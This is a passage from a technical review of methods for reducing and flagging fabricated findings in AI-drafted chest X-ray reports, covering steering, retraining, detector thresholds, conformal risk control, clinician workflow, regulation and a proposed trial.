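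Nooralahzadeh and colleagues point out that the strength is adjustable and that each type of error has its own list, so a hospital could tune the method to limit false findings. This is reasonable, but their study includes no setting that reduced them. They chose the strength and the number of features using overall quality metrics on 200 validation reports, and suppressing features without boosting any made at least one metric worse on at least one model.

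The method suppressed any feature that appeared on both the suppress and boost lists. This rule was meant to minimize hallucinations, but it may have made fabrication worse. At layer 20, switching off feature 30874 reduced missing findings by 0.14 per report but added 0.33 false findings. The feature ranked near the top of the suppress list for missing findings and the boost list for false findings, so the rule would probably have suppressed it. The same applies to feature 1925 at layer 16. Switching it off reduced location errors by 0.08 per report but added 0.37 missing findings and 0.15 false ones. The effects of single features may not add up when many change at once, but a version that gave priority to reducing false findings would be worth testing.

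The results were more favorable on IU-Xray. With no retuning, steering reduced missing findings by 850 but added 223 false ones, a 10% increase in fabrication. Total errors fell by 7%. That trade-off could be worthwhile where a radiologist checks every draft and omissions are the greater danger.

### Harmful features differ between models

A list of harmful features would be more useful if it worked on any generator. The three models have separate dictionaries, so their features cannot be matched by number. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues took the top 100 features on each list and calculated their average effect on each of the four types of error. They then compared these four averages between models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when both sets of averages are in the same proportions.

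The boost lists were very similar across models, with scores of 0.91 to 0.95. The suppress lists were less similar, with a score of only 0.25 between LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models share good reporting habits, such as going through the anatomy in order or stating clearly that a condition is absent, but that each has its own harmful stock phrases. One of RadVLM's is a run of denials at the end of the report: "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema. No pneumonia." The feature for this pattern had 98% of its activations in the second half of the report.

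Four numbers capture little about 100 features. If disturbing any model tends to add false and missing findings, the boost lists would look alike even if their features were unrelated. The difference between the boost and suppress lists is also less clear than the paper states. On a second similarity measure, their confidence intervals overlap for RadVLM and CheXOne, although the paper's text reports no overlap for any pair.

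Nobody has shown that a suppress list built for one model works on another, so a developer would have to build one for each generator and probably rebuild it after every update. Building the list for RadVLM took about 27 hours of computing on one data-center graphics processor.

The method changes only the language model, so it cannot correct errors the image encoder makes in processing the X-ray. In *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering*, Lyu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead edit dictionary features in the image encoder, but their experiments use everyday photographs.

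### Removing false comparisons

Steering might be easier when it targets a narrower error. In February 2026, Li and colleagues tried to remove only references to earlier scans that the model had not received. This error is well suited to steering because the correction is the same for every patient, which is to describe the current scan and leave out the comparison.

The method starts from pairs of reports on the same X-ray. One is the radiologist's original and the other is an edited copy without references to earlier scans. Li and colleagues matched 84,631 such pairs from MIMIC-CXR and built their steering vectors from 5,000 of them. They fed both versions through the generator, took the hidden state of the last token at every layer, and subtracted one from the other:

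difference = z(X-ray, original report) − z(X-ray, edited report)

A language model then sorted the findings into classes, including "improved", "worsened", "unchanged" and "device-related". For each class, the researchers found the main direction in which the differences varied. They combined these directions into one vector, v, and steered against it during generation:

h′ = ‖h‖ × norm(h / ‖h‖ + λv)

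Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and norm rescales a vector to length 1. The strength λ is negative, which pushes the state away from comparisons. The state's length stays the same so that later layers receive numbers of the usual size.

The main test used BiomedGPT, a general medical model, on 1,000 MIMIC-CXR cases. It wrote only the impression, the short summary at the end of a report. Steering worked best at the output of the attention steps, with λ at −0.3:

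| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score from FilBERT, a classifier that detects references to earlier scans | 0.237 | 0.189 |
| Sentences per report with a comparison, by keyword search | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Share of tokens in phrases such as "unchanged" | 0.0081 | 0.0079 |
| F1 over 14 chest X-ray labels | 0.224 | 0.321 |

Random and shuffled vectors did not suppress comparisons, so the effect depends on the steering vector's direction. But although the classifier score fell by 20% and the sentence count by 26%, the share of comparison phrases hardly changed. This could happen if steering made the impressions shorter, with fewer sentences of every kind.

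The four printed examples support that explanation. Each steered impression is much shorter than the original and omits more than comparisons. One patient's reference report listed free air in the abdomen, pulmonary edema, atelectasis and small effusions. The original draft mentioned "interval progression of pulmonary edema". The steered draft left out the unsupported comparison, but also the edema itself, which was a correct finding. It also changed the reported location of a catheter's tip from the large vein above the heart to a different vein. This example does not fit Li and colleagues' description of the removal as surgical.

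The rise in F1 is even harder to interpret. One variant, which turns the vector into an extra input token, was also tested at a strength of zero. As expected, its classifier score and share of comparison phrases then matched those of the unsteered model, but its F1 was 0.295 rather than 0.224. Almost three quarters of the reported gain of 0.097 therefore appears without steering. The baseline may have been scored differently, in which case the real improvement is closer to 0.026.

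Results on other data and models were mixed. The clearest success was on IU-Xray, where steering every layer of BiomedGPT lowered both measures of comparison, the classifier score (from 0.198 to 0.124) and the share of comparison phrases (from 0.166 to 0.120), with almost no change in F1. On CheXpert Plus, the setting with the lowest classifier score increased the share of comparison phrases. The vector came from MIMIC-CXR in both cases, but the best strength and place to apply it differed between datasets, so a hospital would still need to tune them.

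On a smaller chest X-ray model, the vector raised the classifier score from 0.270 to 0.290. A simpler vector, built from 50 hand-picked pairs whose members differed by only a word or so, lowered it to 0.222.

Steering changed nothing on LLaVA-Med. Li and colleagues attribute this to its design, which places image tokens before the text, whereas BiomedGPT uses the image separately at many layers. A simpler explanation is that LLaVA-Med had almost nothing to correct, since its original classifier score was 0.051 and its share of comparison phrases was zero. MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad also place image tokens before the text, and steering changed their reports, so this design doesn't prevent steering in general.

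### Does the vector isolate comparison style?

Li and colleagues argue that averaging the class directions separates the style of comparing scans from clinical content. Each direction should contain the same style plus content of its own, such as worsening disease, so averaging should preserve the style and cancel the content.

Before the averaging, however, a procedure called QR decomposition removes from each direction after the first whatever it shares with the earlier ones, then scales each remainder to length 1. The later directions therefore lose what they shared with the first, which is what the average was supposed to preserve.

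In a two-dimensional example of the problem, the first number represents comparison style and the second represents clinical content. The class directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both consist mostly of style.

- **Plain average:** the mean is (0.9, 0.3), which becomes (0.95, 0.32) at length 1.
- **QR, then average:** the second direction shares 0.8 × (1, 0) with the first. Removing this leaves (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1). The mean of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71).

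The plain average is mainly style, while the published method weights content and style equally. However, the method's result depends on the order of the classes, and nothing about the classes determines which order is right. If (0.8, 0.6) comes first, it gives (0.99, −0.14), which is almost pure style.

The calculation also never uses a direction that represents only clinical content, so it cannot ensure that the final vector is independent of content. This may be why steering removed real findings in the printed examples. The method can still suppress comparisons because (0.71, 0.71) has a large style component. Its advantage over the simpler vectors may come from sorting the findings into classes. Comparing it with a plain average of the same class directions would show whether QR helps, but the published comparisons do not include that average.

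### Better diagnosis or a shifted threshold

Steering can also appear to improve a model by making it more willing to report disease. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (June 2026), Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues tested this possibility on a simpler task. They asked three models whether a child's chest X-ray showed pneumonia and compared the raw scores for "Yes" and "No". The test set had 390 X-rays with pneumonia and 234 normal ones.

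Each steering vector was the average hidden state of 30 positive examples minus that of 30 negative examples. One vector came from sentences about pneumonia and another from X-rays with and without it. A third, used as a control, came from affirmative and negative phrasing unrelated to disease.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, MedGemma answered yes too rarely, so any push toward yes improved its F1. Steering raised F1 from 0.576 to 0.868 with the pneumonia sentences and to 0.859 with the X-rays, but the control vector raised it slightly more, to 0.873.

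Farina and colleagues then chose a suitable threshold for each version on separate X-rays. With these thresholds, MedGemma's F1 was 0.891 without steering and between 0.885 and 0.899 with it, which is no clear improvement. CheXOne's F1 rose from 0.853 to 0.867 with the pneumonia sentences, but this difference could be due to chance. At the fixed threshold, random vectors of the same strength also produced large changes, and CheXOne's chosen vectors gave results within or near the range of the random ones.

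Only NV-Reason, a chest X-ray model with 3 billion parameters, still improved with steering after calibration. Steering with sentences raised its F1 from 0.769 to 0.862, and steering with X-rays raised it to 0.873. However, the unsteered model did no better than answering yes for every child in this test set, which also gives an F1 of 0.769 (780/1,014). The unsteered model also gave very little probability to "Yes" and "No" as answers, and steering raised this considerably. Part of the gain therefore probably came from getting the model to answer in the required format, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge. Even when steered, the model classified about 40% of the normal X-rays as pneumonia.

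The study tested one question rather than report writing, but its controls would also suit reports. On MIMIC-CXR, steered RadVLM had fewer missing findings and more false ones, as we would expect if steering had simply made the model more likely to mention abnormalities. A fair test would compare steering with an easier way of producing longer reports, such as a different prompt, at the same number of missing findings. If steering gave fewer false findings in that comparison, it would be doing more than changing the model's threshold for mentioning an abnormality.

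### Retraining the generator instead

Developers can also reduce errors by changing the model's weights. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) retrained a model to reduce the same false comparisons that Li and colleagues later targeted with steering. They took 19,806 reports that referred to earlier scans and had GPT-4 write versions without those references. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model to raise the probability of the edited version and lower that of the original.

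The standard method penalizes every sentence of the original report, including the correct ones. The researchers therefore also tried giving sentences without comparisons half weight or no weight. A keyword search counted comparisons in 1,383 test reports, and a radiologist or radiology resident checked 33 studies for major errors:

| Version | Sentences with a comparison, per report | Reports with a major error |
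|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 64% |
| Ordinary training on the edited reports | 1.28 | 61% |
| Preference training, all sentences equal | 0.42 | 64% |
| Preference training, other sentences at half weight | 0.28 | 85% |
| Preference training, other sentences ignored | 0.39 | 70% |

Preference training reduced references to earlier exams by 69% to 79%, while steering BiomedGPT on MIMIC-CXR reduced them by 26%. These figures are only roughly comparable because the models, report sections and keyword lists differed. Ordinary training on edited reports hardly helped, perhaps partly because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references from those reports.

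The version with the fewest comparisons also had the most reports with major errors, 28 of 33 compared with 21 for the original model. The sample is too small to establish that the training caused the increase, but the result is a good reason to check for other errors besides the one a correction targets.

One advantage of steering is that a hospital can turn it off when the patient has an earlier scan. A model trained never to compare scans may lose the ability to do so, which radiologists need.

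For errors in general, researchers have mostly used reinforcement learning. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to RadVLM. The model wrote eight reports for each X-ray, and RadCliQ scored them against the radiologist's report. Training then made reports with above-average scores more probable and the others less so, in proportion to

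advantage = (score − average of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

This raised RadVLM's GREEN score from 29.1 to 32.7, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with about 1 point from steering. The average report also shrank from 207 to 171 characters, so added length does not explain the higher score. It took about 350 hours of computing on one graphics processor, roughly 13 times as long as building the feature lists.

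The result depends heavily on what the training rewards. When Gundersen and colleagues rewarded RadGraph-F1 instead, reports shrank to 93 characters and GREEN fell to 23.5. *Astra* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also improved its CT report generator, and that performance depended strongly on the choice of reward.

A reward that counts errors directly seems more promising for reducing fabrication. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) used one to train a chest X-ray generator called UniRG-CXR. The generator made four or more errors in 14.8% of its reports, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. In a version trained with the other rewards but not the error count, the number of errors stopped falling. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards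 the model for locating each part of the chest correctly and describing what is there before it writes the report.

Steering and retraining can also be combined. Developers had already trained CheXOne with reinforcement learning, and steering still raised its GREEN score by 2.6 points. But CheXOne started with the lowest score of the three steered models and was tested without the reasoning steps it can produce before a report, so it may have had more room to improve than its training suggests.

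## Setting a threshold and showing flags to clinicians

Steering and retraining leave many fabricated findings in the draft, so hospitals still need to detect them. To use a detector, a hospital has to choose a threshold, decide what happens to flagged findings, and find out whether the flags help radiologists catch more errors.

### False alarms when fabrication is rare

Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 findings, of which 100 are fabricated. The detector catches 80% of the fabricated ones and has a false positive rate of 10%. It raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones, so 47% of its flags are right. If a better generator fabricates only 20 findings in 1,000, the same detector raises 16 correct flags and 98 false ones, and only 14% are right. In general, if π is the share of findings that are fabricated, R is recall and F is the false positive rate:

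precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

For half of its flags on the better generator's reports to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to 1.6% and still catch 80% of fabrications.

Error rates this low already occur when a model works from text. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, residents found unsupported content in 11 of 920 reorganized reports. A detector that caught 80% of these reports, with a false positive rate of 10%, would flag about nine of them along with about 91 reports that had no unsupported content.

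### Weighing missed errors against false alarms

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a fabrication than to raise a false flag. Suppose that the detector in the first example can run at three thresholds (again with invented figures). The last three columns give the total cost, counted in false flags, if one missed fabrication is as bad as 2, 5 or 20 false flags:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed | False flags | Cost at 2 | Cost at 5 | Cost at 20 |
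|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 25% | 10 | 225 | 245 | 275 | **425** |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 20 | 90 | 130 | **190** | 490 |
| High | 60% | 3% | 40 | 27 | **107** | 227 | 827 |

The high threshold is best for minor errors and the low one for dangerous errors. The best threshold also depends on how common fabrications are. With only 20 fabrications in 1,000 findings, the middle threshold is best even when a miss is as bad as 20 false flags.

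A detector that outputs real probabilities can apply this rule to each finding separately. If p is the chance that a finding is fabricated and a miss is as bad as k false flags, then flagging has an expected cost of 1 − p and not flagging has an expected cost of pk. Flagging is better when

p > 1 / (1 + k)

The severity weights in Baharoon and colleagues' CRIMSON score (1, 0.5 and 0.25) could set the relative harm of missing each type of error. If missing an urgent error is as bad as 20 false flags, the thresholds are about 5% for urgent findings, 9% for other actionable ones and 17% for those that need no action. Benign findings have a weight of zero, so they would never get a flag.

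ReXTrust's scores are not probabilities because of its balanced training, but if they are otherwise accurate, they convert as follows:

p / (1 − p) = score / (1 − score) × π / (1 − π)

The urgent threshold of 5% corresponds to a score of 0.31 when 10% of findings are fabricated, and 0.71 when 2% are. A hospital that kept a cutoff of 0.31 after switching to a generator that fabricates fewer findings would get far too many flags.

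Filtering by severity could remove a large share of the flags. In Corbière and colleagues' CT reports, radiologists rated 71% of the findings that a language model had added as clinically insignificant. If the same proportion held in the first example, only about 23 of the 170 flags would point to a clinically significant fabrication. Real fabrications may be more or less serious than these artificial ones.

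### What conformal risk control guarantees

Zhang and colleagues set RadFlag's threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that limits how often a chosen kind of mistake occurs. RadFlag counts how many of its extra reports support a sentence and flags the sentence if the count is below the threshold, λ. The mistake to limit is flagging a true sentence, so a sentence has a loss of 1 if RadFlag flags it even though the reference report supports it, and 0 otherwise.

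Raising λ flags more sentences, so the average loss can only stay the same or rise. The method uses labelled calibration data to find the largest λ that satisfies

c / (c + 1) × L(λ) + 1 / (c + 1) ≤ α

Here c is the size of the calibration set, L(λ) is the average loss on it, and α is the user's chosen limit. (The published formula inverts the first fraction, which makes little difference for a large set. It also specifies the smallest λ, which would be zero and flag nothing.) With an α of 0.05 and 300 calibration reports, the average loss can be at most about 4.7%. These settings gave thresholds of 6 for MedVersa and 4 for RaDialog.

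The expected loss on new data is guaranteed to be no more than α as long as the calibration data and the new data are exchangeable, which means that they behave like random draws from the same source. The detector doesn't have to be good, since even one that flags at random could meet the limit by flagging very little.

The limit is also less strict than Zhang and colleagues' informal description of it as a cap on the proportion of factual statements that get a flag. L(λ) is an average over all sentences, including the fabricated ones, which always have a loss of zero. In their test, RadFlag falsely flagged 3.8% of all sentences for MedVersa and 4.5% for RaDialog, both within the limit. These false flags made up 6.0% of true sentences for MedVersa and 8.6% for RaDialog.

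An average can hide large differences between types of finding. RadFlag flagged 9 of MedVersa's 42 true sentences about devices (21%), but only 7 of 334 about the pleura (2%). These counts are based on the assumption that two of the paper's column headings are swapped, since the columns add up to the published totals only that way. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each category, which would require more calibration data.

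A tighter limit makes flags more reliable, but fewer fabrications are caught. With an α of 0.02, the share of flags that were correct for MedVersa rose from 73% to 82%, while the share of fabrications caught fell from 28% to 16%.

A developer could calibrate a probe in the same way, using its score in place of RadFlag's count. Moving either detector to another hospital breaks the assumption, because the patients, equipment and reporting style change. The limit can fail even if the detector flags the same share of true sentences as before. About 63% of MedVersa's test sentences were true. If 95% were true at the new hospital and RadFlag still flagged 6% of the true sentences, false flags would make up 5.7% of all sentences.

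The assumption also fails when the generator changes. For RaDialog, 4 was the highest threshold that met the limit, so using MedVersa's threshold of 6 would have exceeded the limit on the calibration data. The guarantee doesn't even cover ordinary MIMIC-CXR reports, because Zhang and colleagues calibrated RadFlag on studies chosen for having few references to earlier scans. Their labels came from GPT-4, so the limit applies to GPT-4's judgments of the reference reports, not to what is on the scan.

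### Why a new model version needs a new probe

A probe's weights apply to particular dimensions of the generator's hidden states. Retraining the generator can change what those dimensions represent, which makes the old weights unreliable. A probe trained on MAIRA-2 did worse than guessing on CheXagent's reports. A minor update would probably reduce the probe's performance less, but measuring the drop requires labelled reports from the new version.

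The best layer for reading the signal can also differ between models. It ranged from layer 10 to layer 17 in Vankadaru and colleagues' study of four medical question-answering models of similar size. The models' error rates ranged from 21% to 57%, so a threshold suited to one would have been wrong for another. Lawal and colleagues found a similar spread in error rates on endoscopy images, even though every model answered the same questions.

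Labels from an old version of the model are only partly reusable for a new one. A developer can run the old reports through the new version and train a probe on the resulting hidden states, which may be a reasonable stopgap. But those reports contain the old version's mistakes, and CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes work best when trained on a model's own errors. The developer also has to reset the threshold, which requires knowing how often the new version fabricates findings.

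Measuring recall takes more labelling as generators improve and fabricate less. Estimating a recall of 80% to within about 8 percentage points takes roughly 100 fabricated findings. Labellers have to check about 1,000 findings to get that many if 10% are fabricated, and about 5,000 if 2% are. Checking a larger share of the high-scoring findings would reduce these numbers, as long as the recall calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

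### What to do with a flagged finding

A system can respond to a flag in four main ways, and each does something different when the flag is wrong:

| Action | If the flag is correct | If the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight the finding | The radiologist checks it and can remove it | The check wastes time, and the radiologist may delete a true finding |
| Withhold the finding | The fabrication disappears | A true finding disappears and becomes an omission |
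| Regenerate the finding | The new text may be correct, or may repeat the error | The new text may replace a true finding with a false one |
| Send the whole report for full reading | The radiologist reads the scan without relying on the draft | The hospital loses the time that the draft would have saved |

Withholding flagged findings is the riskiest option. In the first example it would remove 80 fabrications and 90 true findings. With the better generator it would remove 16 fabrications and 98 true findings, or about six true findings for each fabrication. If one of those true findings were a pneumothorax, the radiologist would have no sign that the generator had reported it. Withholding also only partly corrects a false denial, because deleting "There is no pneumothorax" removes the false reassurance but leaves the pneumothorax out of the report.

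Zhang and colleagues deleted every flagged sentence. For MedVersa, this removed 147 fabricated sentences and 54 true ones, and the automatic quality scores hardly changed. Filtering can lower accuracy on difficult material. On Wienholt and colleagues' set of 60 CT images, semantic entropy filtering left GPT-4o with five answers, only one of which was correct (20%, compared with 35% before filtering).

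Regenerating a flagged finding takes no human time, but confident errors tend to come back. If the system also keeps rewriting a finding until the probe stops flagging it, the versions that pass will include fabrications the probe can't detect. The probe's score on the final text is then less trustworthy than its test results suggest.

Sending a report for full reading keeps every finding, but it works only if the detector can pick out bad reports. Zhang and colleagues tested this by selecting reports with at least two flagged sentences. For MedVersa, this selected 57 of 208 reports, which averaged 4.2 fabricated sentences each, compared with 1.9 in the rest. Reading that 27% in full would have covered about 46% of the fabrications. For RaDialog, the selected 29% of reports contained about 36% of the fabrications, not much better than choosing at random.

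Highlighting is probably the best default, with a full reading for reports that have several flags or one urgent flag. But a radiologist might assume that the system had checked any text without a highlight, which in the first example would include 20 fabrications. Highlights could also be lost before they reach the radiologist. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, a trial with 20 radiologists, the readers copied the draft from one system and pasted it into another, which could easily remove any highlighting.

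### Do radiologists catch the errors?

Several studies have found that AI drafts save time. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, by Jonathan Huang and colleagues at Northwestern University, tested a model that drafts X-ray reports in live practice. Documentation became 15.5% more efficient with no loss of clinical accuracy, according to Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found a much larger effect, with the median time per chest X-ray report falling from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays it fell to 12 seconds. If a normal report contains ten statements, the radiologist has about one second to compare each with the image.

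Signed reports contained errors before AI was used to draft them. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers found false positive findings in 11.3% of ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports. (The count printed beside the 11.3% doesn't match it and seems to belong to another figure.) These averages don't show how many fabrications remain after a radiologist has edited the draft, which is what matters for a flagging system.

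The best evidence on that question comes from simpler AI tools. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) summarizes reader studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays. The AI's false positive rates ranged from 5.8% to 27.6% before radiologists reviewed its findings and from 2.4% to 12.6% afterward. The radiologists apparently removed a little more than half of the false nodules.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a worse result. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with an AI suggestion attached, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated only 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers 45.5%, down from 82.3%. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.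 Correct suggestions probably raised the higher figures, so the drops may exaggerate the harm, and unaided reading would be a better baseline.

Radiologists can find planted errors when that is their task. In Corbière and colleagues' study, radiologists logged an average of 4.2 errors in CT reports with five to seven inserted errors, and almost none in reports without any. But they were annotating reports for a benchmark, with no patients waiting. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that automation bias grows as checking becomes more complex. Radiologists are therefore more likely to miss an invented faint nodule, which is hard to rule out, than an invented pacemaker.

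None of these studies tested whether flags on doubtful statements help. A flag could counter automation bias by directing attention to the right sentence, but it is also AI advice, and radiologists could follow it when it is wrong. The same paper cites a study in which incorrect prompts from older detection software caused readers to miss cancers they had found without it.

Too many flags may also lead radiologists to ignore them. Many radiology AI tools have failed because they raised too many alerts for radiologists to double-check, according to Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*. In the first example, a report with ten findings gets 1.7 flags on average, which take 17 seconds to check at ten seconds each. If drafting saves a minute and a half per report, most of that saving remains. But *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation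 in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds, so checking the flags would take longer than the 14.4 seconds saved.

### Products and rules in late 2026

In the United States, AI that drafts reports directly from images is still experimental. After the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) opened a consultation in August 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with AI but none with generative AI. Companies can't sell these drafting tools without authorization, but Palmer reports that radiology practices already use several in research studies approved by ethics boards.

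The FDA has given at least three of them breakthrough designation, which offers closer contact with the agency and faster review but does not permit sales. Cognita, owned by the practice group Radiology Partners, received it in March 2026, and Aidoc received it in June. In November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced a third. Harrison.ai states that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study and contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, but neither figure measures fabrication. By the company's count, only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization.

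Related products are already on sale. Mosaic Clinical Technologies (2026), another part of Radiology Partners, reports that thousands of radiologists use its software, which builds a report while the radiologist reads the scan. HOPPR's Presto assembles drafts from the findings of separate AI models that the practice selects (Imaging Technology News, *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). In September, the FDA cleared a DeepHealth tool that uses a foundation model to mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays but does not draft reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

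None of these products is publicly known to check its text with a probe on hidden states, though a vendor could do so without announcing it.

The FDA has not set a limit for fabricated findings. Its August consultation, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a discussion paper and creates no requirements. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarizes the consultation's main ideas. Risk would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Companies would test devices on benchmarks and then confirm the results clinically, for example through shadow deployment, in which the system runs on real patients without influencing their care. After release, they might repeat the benchmarks and have clinicians review samples of the output.

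The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, although Lenz notes that it has been reluctant to do so in practice. Tracking the share of findings that a probe flags could help with this monitoring. A sudden rise might mean that the generator is fabricating more or that an update has made the probe obsolete, so clinicians would still need to check a sample. Vendors that build on another company's model may have to monitor that model as well, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026).

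The consultation drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is particularly strong for probes, since hospitals rarely have the model's weights. The FDA seems unwilling to rely on users alone. In April it rejected arguments for exempting some radiology AI from clearance, including a broad claim about users' ability to detect performance problems, AuntMinnie reported.

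The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment. It requires such systems to have suitable accuracy and human oversight, and it mentions automation bias, but it sets no maximum rate of fabricated findings.

### A trial that could show benefit

A useful trial would measure the fabricated findings that remain in the signed report. Radiologists would edit drafts from a real generator, with each draft randomly assigned to one of four conditions: no flags, flags from a probe, flags from a text-only verifier, or the same number of flags placed at random. The random flags would show whether highlighting alone makes radiologists more careful. The trial needs the text-only verifier because it matched ReXTrust on MAIRA-2's reports without access to the scan and is easier to maintain.

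The main outcome would be the number of fabricated findings per signed report. The trial would also have to measure omissions, reading time, and how many true findings radiologists deleted, since flags could improve the main outcome while making any of these worse. A separate panel would decide which findings are real from the scans and any follow-up CT, without seeing the drafts. The analysis should report unflagged fabrications separately, to show whether radiologists became less careful with unflagged text.

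Suppose that radiologists without flags leave 40% of fabrications in the report, roughly as in the nodule studies, and that flags reduce this to 25%. The trial would need about 150 fabricated findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten findings per report, each group would need about 150 reports if 10% of findings are fabricated, or 760 if 2% are. The actual number of reports needed would be higher because reports edited by the same radiologist are not independent.

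The drafts in the trial should contain fabrications at the rate expected in use. Adding extra errors would allow a smaller trial, but radiologists who see an error in every report will probably check more carefully than they would in practice. Before the trial, the system should run in shadow mode at each hospital, with its flags hidden from radiologists, so that its developers can set the threshold on local reports.
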